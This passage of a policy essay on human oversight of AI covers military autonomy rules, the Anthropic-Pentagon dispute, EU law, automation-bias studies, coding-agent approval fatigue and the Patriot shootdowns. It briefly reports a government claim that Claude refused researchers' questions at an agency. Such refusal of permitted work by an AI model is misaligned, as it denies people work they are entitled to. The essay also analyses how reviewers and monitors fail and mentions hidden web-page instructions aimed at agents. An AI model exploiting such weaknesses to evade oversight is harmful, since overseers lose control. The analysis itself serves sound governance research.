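The memorandum does not contain the phrase "human judgment". It requires AI systems to be controllable and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". That is closer to having a person on the loop than to having one approve each act. The revised directive could still keep the old phrase, since the memorandum doesn't order its removal. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter how the department would reduce the risks of any revision that shortened testing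 or curtailed human judgment over the use of force.

No revised directive appears to have become public by early December, three months after the deadline. The department may have finished one without publishing it, because the law requires it to report any change to the defence committees within 30 days, but not to the public. Plans for a new military command for autonomous warfare have moved faster. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November set out steps towards the command, which is due to start operating by 1 October 2027.

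Some senators want to put human responsibility for these weapons into statute through an amendment to the annual defense bill. Unlike the directive, a statute would bind future defense secretaries. A Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons by July (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). The bill was still not final in early October, when the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* described its plans for a robotics command. The amendment may not survive, because provisions that only the Senate supports often disappear in negotiations with the House.

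### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to four AI companies: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It later asked them to allow the use of their models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk, which bars its products from defence contracts.

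Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that autonomous weapons might prove critical for national defence but that today's frontier systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. The state of American law lends some support to a contractual limit, because a promise to use a model only lawfully rules out very little here. US policy permits autonomous weapons, and the Congressional Research Service notes that Congress has not legislated on the department's use of AI models or their reliability.

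The Pentagon's argument was mainly about who should decide. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that Hegseth said the company had to accept any use the Pentagon deemed lawful. Military leaders, unlike a supplier, answer to elected officials. The June memorandum similarly requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system troops depend on, or prevent its use. The Pentagon also worried that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation, leading to deaths. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the government supported this concern by showing that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms of use.

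The courts have split. In August a federal court in California found that the designation was invalid under one statute and that it unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation 2–1 under another statute. The majority did not think that law required a bad motive, and considered it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment, and that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals.

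Seventeen former national security officials have asked the full appeals court to reconsider the ruling, arguing that it could discourage developers from setting any safeguards at all (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). These cases concern the designation and will not settle how much human judgment an autonomous weapon needs. The department is not publicly known to use Claude, or any other frontier model, inside such a weapon.

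Anthropic wanted a rule banning a named use, while the Pentagon wanted a standard that it would interpret itself. Each side's strongest argument is a reason for Congress to decide. A supplier has no mandate to set limits for the armed forces, and its limits last only until the buyer finds another supplier. A department that judges its own compliance gives everyone else little assurance.

### Bright lines in civilian law

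The AI Act's oversight duties are flexible, except for one fixed rule in Article 14(5). It covers remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that compares faces in a railway station with a list of wanted people. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. The rule does not cover a phone that checks its owner's face, since the phone only confirms that someone is who they claim to be.

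A broad exception lets police, migration, border control and asylum authorities skip the second check where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate, so a shopkeeper using such a system could face a stricter rule than the police. A false match probably does the most harm when these authorities use the system, because it can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border. Under one of the Act's recitals, the two people may include the system's operator, and the check should not cause unnecessary delay.

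Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, is an older bright-line rule that has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

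The obvious way to avoid Article 22 is to put an employee between the score and the decision, so that the decision is no longer based "solely" on automated processing. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made this harder in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to lend. More than five years after the rule began to apply, its key word, "solely", was thus found to depend on a standard, because someone has to judge how much reliance on the score is too much.

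California's law of September 2026 against AI-only firing decisions raises the same problem. A bright-line rule suits dismissal, which is a definite event with serious consequences and rarely has to happen within the hour. But the law still allows a manager to confirm whatever the system recommends, and that approval can become a formality.

The US Department of Homeland Security has a similar rule for its own staff, who may not rely solely on AI output to arrest or search people, impose civil penalties or deny government benefits. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that a revised directive allows the department's chief AI officer to waive any of the directive's requirements, including its prohibitions, as long as the exception is consistent with law and government-wide policy. The officer must consult other officials and document the reasons. This waiver power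 turns a clear prohibition into something like a standard that one official applies.

### One agent, three acts

The online shop's agent from the first section can illustrate both forms. Suppose that, besides repairing the website, it drafts emails to suppliers, pays their invoices and maintains the production database, which holds the live records of customers and orders. In a typical week it drafts 400 emails, pays 60 invoices and does not need to delete the database. None of this work is likely to be high-risk under the AI Act, so the shop has to choose its own form of oversight.

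An employee required to approve each email draft would need almost seven hours a week at a minute per draft. She would gain little, because a draft has no effect until somebody sends it, and if she sends the emails herself, she is already approving them. If the agent sends them, a standard makes more sense. Staff can read the sensitive messages, check a sample of the others and correct most mistakes with a second email.

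Invoices are harder. At three minutes each, approving all 60 would take three hours a week, which the shop could manage. A pure standard would leave the shop open to a common fraud, in which a criminal poses as a known supplier and asks for payment to a new bank account. The money may be gone before anyone asks whether the oversight was appropriate. A rule that a person must approve payments over €1,000 wouldn't stop a fraudster who sends invoices for €950. The shop would do better to require approval for the first payment to any new account, and for any payment that takes a supplier's monthly total above a limit. The agent could pay the rest, with occasional checks.

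Deleting the database is a clear case for approval. The agent might mistake the database for an old test copy and delete it in seconds, and a later finding of poor oversight would not bring back the orders. Approval would take a few minutes a year at most. The rule is hard to word because the agent could destroy the same data by overwriting every record or by deleting the backups first. It should therefore cover any action that leaves the shop unable to restore its live data. The agent's account should also lack permission to take such an action until a person grants it, so that compliance does not depend on how the agent interprets the rule.

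| Act | How often | Can the shop undo it? | Is it easy to define? | Better form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting an email | 400 a week | Yes, until someone sends it | Yes | Standard, with samples |
| Paying an invoice | 60 a week | Sometimes | Yes, apart from split payments | Approval for new accounts and large totals, a standard for the rest |
| Deleting the production database | Almost never | Only from a good backup | By its effect, not by the command | Approval every time |

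### Combining the two

An approval rule works best if the act is rare and hard to undo, if drafters can define it so that the same harm can't easily happen under another name, and if a person has time to decide. Nuclear launch meets the first two conditions but sometimes leaves too little time to decide. Shooting down a salvo of missiles doesn't meet the first condition and also leaves too little time.

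A standard suits acts that are frequent, varied and mostly correctable. It also needs somebody outside the organisation to check later how people applied it. The American directive largely lacks this outside check, but regulators and courts will provide it under the AI Act.

The law should set a general standard, list a few acts that always need approval, and require any waiver to be reported to somebody outside the organisation. The Pentagon already does something like this with software. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction, in effect since 8 September 2026, that puts all AI-generated code through much the same review and testing as human-written code. AI-generated changes to security-critical or safety-critical functions also need a person's approval. The department can require this for code but not for each shot a weapon fires,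 because a programmer usually has time to read a change before it takes effect.

Legislators should not write the whole list of acts that need approval. Kaplow's point about frequency applies to the work of writing a rule, while the work of approval falls on the people who approve each act. The best candidates for a statutory approval rule are therefore acts that are common across the economy but rare for each approver. Dismissing an employee is one, since it happens somewhere every day but any one manager does it only occasionally. Deleting the shop's database is also rare, but what should count as deletion depends on how the shop stores and backs up its data, so the shop is better placed than a legislature to write that rule.

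## When is a human reviewer only nominal?

An approval rule works only if the reviewer can notice a bad request and refuse it. Otherwise the oversight is nominal, even if nobody intended it to be.

### How approval becomes a formality

Suppose a developer at the online shop supervises several coding agents, which ask her permission before they run a command. On the first morning she reads every request, but she soon learns that nearly all are harmless, such as listing the files in a folder. If one request in 500 is harmful, she could approve every request unread and be right 99.8% of the time.

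The requests also interrupt her other work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Approving takes one keystroke, while refusing means finding another way to do the job. If her manager counts finished tasks, refusing also makes her look slow.

Careful reading doesn't help a reviewer much if she sees only the agent's own description of a command. To check it independently, she needs another source, such as the log of what the agent did, and reading that may take longer than the task itself. People are also more likely to agree with an AI's answer if they see it before forming their own. Mitchell and colleagues therefore suggest that reviewers sometimes record their own view first.

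Over months, her skill may fade too. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automation leaves people with the hardest cases while taking away the practice that prepared them. There is some evidence of this from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced AI. Doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% after. The study was observational, so something else may explain part of the drop.

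### The reporting on Lavender

The most serious allegation of nominal review concerns the war in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call reported on Lavender, an AI system the Israeli army used to mark people as suspected militants. According to the summary in Longreads (2024), the system marked tens of thousands of people, and early in the war officers could adopt its lists without checking why someone was listed or looking at the raw intelligence. One source said that staff often acted as a "rubber stamp" and normally spent about "20 seconds" on a target before authorising a bombing, just to check that the target was male.

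According to the same investigation, Lavender's error rate was 10% (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024). If both figures are right, the lists contained thousands of wrongly marked people. Checking a target's sex would reveal some of these mistakes, but not those in which the system had confused a man with a militant. On this account, what the officers checked matters more than how long they took, because spending two minutes on the same question would have caught hardly any more errors.

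The army disputes the account. It said at the time that the system's output was only advisory and that people made the key decisions. In a later statement to the Associated Press, which Fortune (2025) published, it said that analysts independently examine targets with high-ranking officers and weigh military advantage against collateral damage.

Outsiders can't settle the matter, because the reports relied on six anonymous intelligence officers and the army has not opened its records. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) calls the claim that operators had only seconds "likely incorrect". Citing a December 2024 *Washington Post* investigation, it attributes the outcome to the levels of confidence that commanders accepted. These remarks are in a footnote to a study of something else, so they aren't a full rebuttal. The *Post* investigation, which the NZ Herald republished,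 also describes a fierce dispute among senior officers over the quality of AI-gathered intelligence. The dispute began years before the war.

The 20-second figure should therefore be treated as an allegation. Both sides agree that people approved the targets, which would have satisfied a rule requiring human approval. If Kahn and colleagues are right, the main fault was the commanders' decision about how much error to accept, not inattention, and a more careful officer further down could not have changed that decision.

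### Experiments on automation bias

Experiments can show how often people accept wrong advice, because the researchers know the right answer. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had only seven or ten seconds to look.

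In most rounds, participants then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The survey described the adviser as either thoroughly tested or still in testing, and the advice was right or wrong at random. People with a moderate background in AI relied on it most. Their estimated chance of switching answers after AI advice was 25%, compared with 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI and 16% for those with the most. These differences are modest, and switching isn't always a mistake, since some of the advice was right.

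In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had also attended university and were 25 or younger. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group in 9.0%. These rates seem to include trials in which the AI was right. For trials in which it was wrong, the researchers estimate rates of 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores.

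Military training may explain the gap, but the study cannot prove it. The public survey dates from 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets were volunteers who were not yet officers. Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. That figure is probably too high, because it appears to include people who had already given the right answer and had no reason to switch.

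Distrusting a system can be as dangerous as trusting it. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it. Training reviewers simply to refuse more often would therefore be a mistake.

These experiments may understate automation bias in daily work, because the advice was wrong so often that participants had reason to stay alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people make significantly more automation bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. So reviewers may become less likely to notice a system's remaining mistakes as it improves.

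A study by Wang and colleagues (2023) shows how a reviewer can become nominal in a system that is still worth using. In a randomised crossover design, 40 clinicians looked for a torn knee ligament on MRI scans both with and without AI assistance. With the AI, their average accuracy rose from about 87% to 96%, but automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they still made. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites this figure as an example of a failure that Article 14 anticipates but cannot prevent. A hospital should probably still use the AI, but it shouldn't treat the clinician as an independent check on the AI.

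Preventing discrimination is one of the main reasons for human oversight in civilian law. A study published in 2025 by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether people correct discrimination by AI. About 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either an AI system designed to be fair or one that discriminated. Participants were equally likely to follow either system. In interviews afterwards, they said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the study concluded that they needed guidance on when to override a recommendation.

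This is a problem for the bank whose recruiters check an agent's rankings. Discrimination often shows up only across many applications, but a recruiter sees one at a time and can usually find some reason for its score. The bank is more likely to detect discrimination by comparing acceptance rates between groups, or by changing the names on test applications, than by asking recruiters to be vigilant.

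Adding a person can also make decisions worse. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of more than a hundred studies in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. The combination tended to lose accuracy where the AI was better than the people and gain it where the people were better. A reviewer who lowers average accuracy by causing a few small errors may still be worth having if she prevents one disaster.

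### People supervising coding agents

Coding agents produce far more requests than a hiring tool. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions also start in a mode that bypasses permission checks.

Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command appeared in place of an ordinary prompt. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue can explain the decline, but not why more than four in five testers failed to refuse the command near the start.

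Anthropic has an interest in these results, because it published them to justify replacing most of the prompts with an automated check. The testers also worked in a test environment, where they had nothing of their own to lose. People may be more careful with their own code, though they may also be more rushed. The exact figures therefore need independent confirmation, but the low catch rate fits the other research on automation bias.

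Users behave differently when the agent presents a plan. They reject 39% of plans, perhaps because a plan comes at a natural pause and describes something they care about. But the agent may not follow even a good plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite research by Dhanorkar and colleagues in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests.

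The central claim of Mitchell and colleagues is that "oversight degrades the overseer". Supervising agents gives people fewer chances to practise the work, so they become worse at spotting mistakes and approve more requests without much thought. If developers count those approvals as successes when training the next version, agents may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to approve, which would make the next reviewer's job harder.

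One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorise. The difference is real, but theirs is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from other kinds of automation or from self-reports. Anthropic's experiment provides evidence of a decline within a single session. The colonoscopy study makes it plausible that months of supervising agents cause a lasting loss of skill, but this is still uncertain.

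### Eight harmful acts a month

Suppose the shop's developer receives 300 prompts a day, one in 500 is harmful, and she catches 40% of the harmful ones, about three times the rate in Anthropic's experiment. In a month of 22 working days she sees 6,600 prompts, about 13 of them harmful. She stops about five of those and approves the other eight.

The shop could ask her about fewer things. It might let the agents read files and run tests without permission, and ask her only about commands that delete data, send it outside the company or change the live site. If this left 30 prompts a day that included 90% of the harmful requests, the other 10% would go through without anyone seeing them.

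| Per month | 300 prompts a day, 40% caught | 30 chosen prompts a day, 40% caught | 30 chosen prompts a day, 80% caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts she reads | 6,600 | 660 | 660 |
| Harmful requests she sees | 13.2 | 11.9 | 11.9 |
| Harmful requests she stops | 5.3 | 4.8 | 9.5 |
| Harmful acts that go through | 7.9 | 8.4 | 3.7 |

Reducing the number of prompts does not by itself improve safety. The share of harmful acts the reviewer stops is the share that reaches her multiplied by the share of those she catches. If 90% reach her and she still catches only 40% of them, she stops 36%, slightly less than the 40% she stopped before. The new arrangement is safer only if she catches more than about 44% of the harmful acts she sees (0.4 / 0.9 ≈ 0.44).

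There are good reasons to expect she would. Harmful requests now make up about one prompt in 56, so she has more reason to look for them. She also has more time for each prompt. If she used to spend 20 seconds on each, or 100 minutes a day, she could now spend more than three minutes on each in the same total time, which is long enough to open the log or check whether a backup exists. But the 80% in the table is an assumption, and the shop would have to measure the real figure.

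### What the law counts as a human decision

If reviewers often miss errors, a law that requires review can make matters worse. In a 2022 article, Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. He argued that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore legitimise flawed systems. An agency can buy a poor algorithm, assign an employee to check its output and point to the employee when somebody complains. Wilson and colleagues quote Green's conclusion that such policies create "a loophole" through which agencies can avoid accountability. They use the term "humanwashing" for advertising a human in the loop without showing what that person achieves.

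Green wants to reverse the burden of proof. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all, and then produce evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public and its representatives would then decide whether to allow the system. This is much more demanding than Article 14, which requires a provider to make oversight possible but doesn't require proof that overseers catch errors.

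The EU Court of Justice addressed a related loophole in the SCHUFA case, ruling that a credit score counts as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, and it withheld the details as a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and the bank made the decision. The German court that referred the case observed that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases.

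The Court reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, applicants could be left without an explanation of their scores. The bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated, and the agency that had calculated it wouldn't have to, because it hadn't formally made a decision.

Under this approach, having a loan officer involved is not enough to avoid the rule, because the test is how much the score determines the result. The judgment concerned a score that one company calculates and another uses, so it doesn't directly settle the case of a bank whose own agent rejects 570 applicants and whose recruiter confirms every rejection with one click. The reasoning still suggests that a court should ask whether the recruiter considered any of the applications, and a bank that wants to avoid Article 22 would be wise to keep evidence that she did.

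### Testing whether review is genuine

Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, points out that Article 14 requires a capability, while a regulator mostly sees evidence of procedure, such as a training certificate or the name of the person in charge. A regulator would learn more from how reviewers behave, although every measure of their behavior can mislead.

The override rate, or how often reviewers reject the system's output, is the easiest measure to collect. A rate of zero over thousands of cases is suspicious, but other rates mean little unless the regulator knows how often the system is wrong. In the shop's example, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.8% of prompts, so Anthropic's 97% approval rate isn't by itself evidence of poor review. A high override rate doesn't prove that review is good either, since reviewers may reject the wrong cases or follow their own prejudices. A firm that knows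 the regulator wants to see overrides can also tell staff to reject a few trivial requests each week.

Time per case can reveal the worst practices, since nobody can read a job application in three seconds. But a long review may only mean that the reviewer left the application open while doing something else, and a short one may be enough for a simple request. Comparing cases is more useful. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether review time grows as the agent's work becomes more complex, and whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise. A recruiter who spends the same 40 seconds on every application, however complicated, probably isn't reading them.

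A firm can measure a reviewer's catch rate directly by seeding the real cases with known errors, making sure they can't do any damage, and counting how many the reviewer finds. It must plant enough errors for the result to be reliable. A reviewer who catches 40% of errors on average will still find at least seven out of ten about one time in 18, so a firm that tests enough reviewers this way will almost certainly get some high scores by chance, and could show the regulator only those. The planted errors must also resemble real ones and stay rare, because blatant errors are easier to find and frequent ones keep reviewers unusually alert. The regulator or an independent tester should therefore choose them.

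Authority to refuse is harder to measure. Reviewers may have it in their job description but be unable to use it and still meet their productivity targets. A regulator could ask for the last ten refusals and find out whether each one stood, how long it delayed the work and what happened to the person who made it. If there were no refusals, the system might be excellent or staff might be afraid to object, so inspectors would need to interview staff without their managers present. Inspectors should also check whether the review screen makes approving easier than refusing, for example by requiring a written explanation for a refusal but only a click for an approval.

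Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers may use the data to judge performance. They also mention Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes unreliable once people have a reason to aim for it. Both problems are smaller if the firm reports results by team instead of by employee. Of the four tests, regulators should rely mainly on seeded errors and on the history of refusals. Override rates and review times are better for deciding which firms to inspect.

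### Is weak review better than none?

The shop's developer misses eight harmful requests a month but stops five. At 20 seconds a prompt, she spends about 37 hours a month on review, or about seven hours for each harmful act she stops. That time is well spent if the act would have deleted the customer database, but not if it would only have broken a test page.

Defenders of weak review can also say that it deters misconduct. An employee tempted to have an agent look up colleagues' salaries may hesitate if somebody might read the request. This probably works on insiders with a job to lose. It is less likely to stop a criminal who hides instructions for the agent in a web page, since he risks little if the developer refuses. Going by Anthropic's figures, the harmful request is more likely to be approved if it appears late in the day, after the developer has approved 50 harmless ones.

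Another defence of review, that it leaves a record, is mainly an argument for good logs, which record what an agent did whether or not anyone approved it. Approval adds the reviewer's name to the record, which helps investigators if the reviewer had a fair chance to see the problem. Otherwise, it may only direct blame at the reviewer.

Whether weak review does more good than harm depends largely on what would happen without it. If the shop would run the same agents anyway, five fewer harmful acts a month are a gain. Green's objection applies when a manager or a legislature accepts the system because review is promised, or when nobody pays for backups and tighter permissions because of that promise. The five acts that the developer stops could then be far fewer than the number her presence made possible. Regulators should therefore let firms keep weak review, but should not accept it as a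 reason to relax any other safeguard until tests with seeded errors have shown how much it catches.

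## What happens when the machine acts faster than people can review?

The shop's developer had about 20 seconds for each prompt, and the agents had to wait for her answer. In air defence, the missile keeps approaching while a person decides. Armed forces have let computers do part of this work for decades, and the American Patriot system shows what can go wrong when they do.

### Patriot's two modes

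A Patriot crew controls up to eight missile launchers from a cabin on a truck. The radar tracks objects in the sky, and the computer helps sort them into friendly, unknown and hostile. The U.S. Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987) describes two ways of engaging a target. In semi-automatic mode, the operators are in the loop because they choose which tracked targets to fire at. In automatic mode, they are on the loop because the system chooses and fires by itself while they watch and can override it. A single switch changes the mode from semi-automatic to automatic.

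John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) recounts that engineers adapted the logic of Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Patriot works lower, where the sky is more crowded and mistakes are more likely. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode.

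Ballistic missiles changed that. Iraqi missiles took three to seven minutes to arrive, according to MIT OpenCourseWare slides on Patriot (2004), and Hawley considers such engagements too complex and too short for a person to take part in each step. Crews used Patriot's automatic mode against these missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. It seemed to work, and the Army came to rely on it.

### Two friendly aircraft

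In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. As the jet began its descent, its flight path met the Patriot system's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Patriot crew, who were watching for ballistic missiles, saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the official inquiry.

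The battery sent the aircraft an electronic request to identify itself and got no answer. A power failure had probably disabled the Tornado's transponder without warning the two men on board. The battery couldn't try the second, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used because it didn't have the codes loaded. Its main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew also lacked a wider picture of the airspace. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

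The inquiry found that the computer's criteria were too broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. US Central Command's investigation concluded that the crew had fired in perceived self-defence and within the rules, and found no negligence (American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004)).

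According to the British account, people decided to launch, but nearly everything they knew about the target came from the system they were supposed to check.

Commanders responded by keeping launchers on standby, so that a battery in automatic mode couldn't fire until somebody made a launcher ready. This extra step failed too, on 2 April, when Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

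Accounts of the launch differ. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's version, in which two batteries and a command centre mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. Each one's report made the others more confident, and the centre ordered the launch. In Hawley's account, radar interference had produced a false missile track. The officer at the centre ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare, but he didn't know, or had forgotten, that the batteries were in automatic mode and would fire as soon as a launcher was ready. The interceptor, which was searching for a ballistic missile, found the F/A-18 instead.

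The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged that Patriot had stopped eight of the nine threatening ballistic missiles it counted, and probably the ninth, and called missile defence in the war a substantial success. But coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the same airspace, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile. Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack, in which most of what approaches is hostile. With so many friendly aircraft in the area, even a very low rate of misclassification was likely to kill somebody. Two of the eleven American Patriot engagements hit friendly aircraft.

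After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that this more or less took Patriot out of the war, since a ballistic missile may land before permission arrives. Longer-term changes included more oversight in the chain of command and training in questioning the computer's classification. The British inquiry led to recommendations for an identification check after take-off and a cockpit warning whenever the transponder fails.

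Training was harder to fix. The Army admitted in a briefing that officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to keep track of aircraft (Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003)). Hawley (2007) reports in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that the Army's board of inquiry called the system "too lethal" for crews with such limited training. Ten years later, he wrote that courses were still not much longer, and that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

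### Targeting at the pace of the Iran campaign

Missile defence has to be fast because missiles are, but offensive targeting has sped up because software can now find possible targets faster than staff used to. In the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026, US forces relied on the Maven Smart System, software from the contractor Palantir that picks out possible targets and passes them to officers. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House committee in May that Maven and a related data platform had enabled strikes on "upwards of 13,000 targets" in a matter of weeks. That averages more than 170 a day, even over the whole period from the start of the war to his testimony.

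Even at this pace, people could have checked every target properly. If a proper check took ten hours of staff time, 170 targets a day would occupy 170 people on ten-hour shifts, which a large military could manage. The quality of the review depends on how many people checked, how long they took and whether they had information from outside the system. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a hearing in Washington on 16 September warned Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions, because targeting may outrun people's ability to verify it. Defense Secretary Hegseth had told senators in the spring that "AI is not making lethal decisions", according to *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026). Hegseth and the witnesses could both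 be right, since an officer can make every decision without having time to verify any of them.

In April, without announcing it, the Pentagon approved a new version of its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedures for choosing what to attack. Bloomberg News, which obtained the text, reported that it describes current systems as ones in which "a human initiates actions" and foresees others "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine says the speed of future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". It also warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight, and it leaves commanders responsible whatever tools they use.

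The Pentagon gave an assurance about a human in the loop and also replied that its AI doesn't "autonomously select or strike targets". That reply describes the present, while the disputed passages come from a chapter about where targeting may go in the future. The doctrine doesn't by itself authorise a particular weapon, but it does show that military planners see a person on the loop as the likely next step.

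### What is known about Minab

On the first day of the war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, next to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Estimates of the death toll range from about 120 children to at least 175 people, most of them children. In March the *New York Times* reported a preliminary finding by Pentagon investigators that US forces were responsible. According to Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth*, which summarises that report, US forces made a targeting mistake while attacking the base, which had once included the school building. Central Command has confirmed that it used AI tools to sift data in the war.

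These accounts do not establish whether AI had any part in choosing the school. More than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth whether Maven had identified the school as a target and whether a person had verified it. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes Claude's involvement as speculation. It also reports the technology scholar Kevin Baker's argument, which is not a finding, that Maven and the officials behind it bore much more of the responsibility. On 2 November, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026) were still setting out, in *Questions for Congress*, what legislators should ask the Pentagon about AI in targeting.

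If the cause was an old record that still showed the building as part of the base, an officer who checked the target against that record would have approved it, however long he took. More automation might have helped in this case. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg News that software could compare each target with public maps and send anything odd to a person for review.

### From approving an act to authorising a mission

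Suppose ten missiles are four minutes away, and detecting them and getting interceptors to them takes two of those minutes. The commander then has 12 seconds to decide on each missile. She can avoid this time pressure by deciding earlier, for example by switching to automatic mode at the start of the shift, but then she has to decide about aircraft and missiles that haven't appeared yet.

An earlier decision is therefore calmer but less well informed, and it involves more people. In the Tornado case, whoever set the criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles had probably done as much to cause the deaths as the crew who fired, without ever seeing the aircraft. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, argue that as military AI becomes more autonomous, human authority moves "upstream" into design, programming and authorisation. It also spreads across designers, commanders and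 operators, which makes it harder to say who decided what.

One response, from Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) in *Meaningful Human Command*, is to judge the human role by the standards of command rather than "control", which they argue assumes simple machines and a person who micromanages them. Many Western armies already practise "mission command", in which a leader states the purpose of an operation, the result she wants and the risk she will accept, then leaves subordinates to work out how to carry it out. A general is still considered in control of her army even though she doesn't approve each rifle shot. On this view, a commander who sends out autonomous weapons with a clear purpose and constraints, and keeps watching how the operation develops, is doing what commanders have always done.

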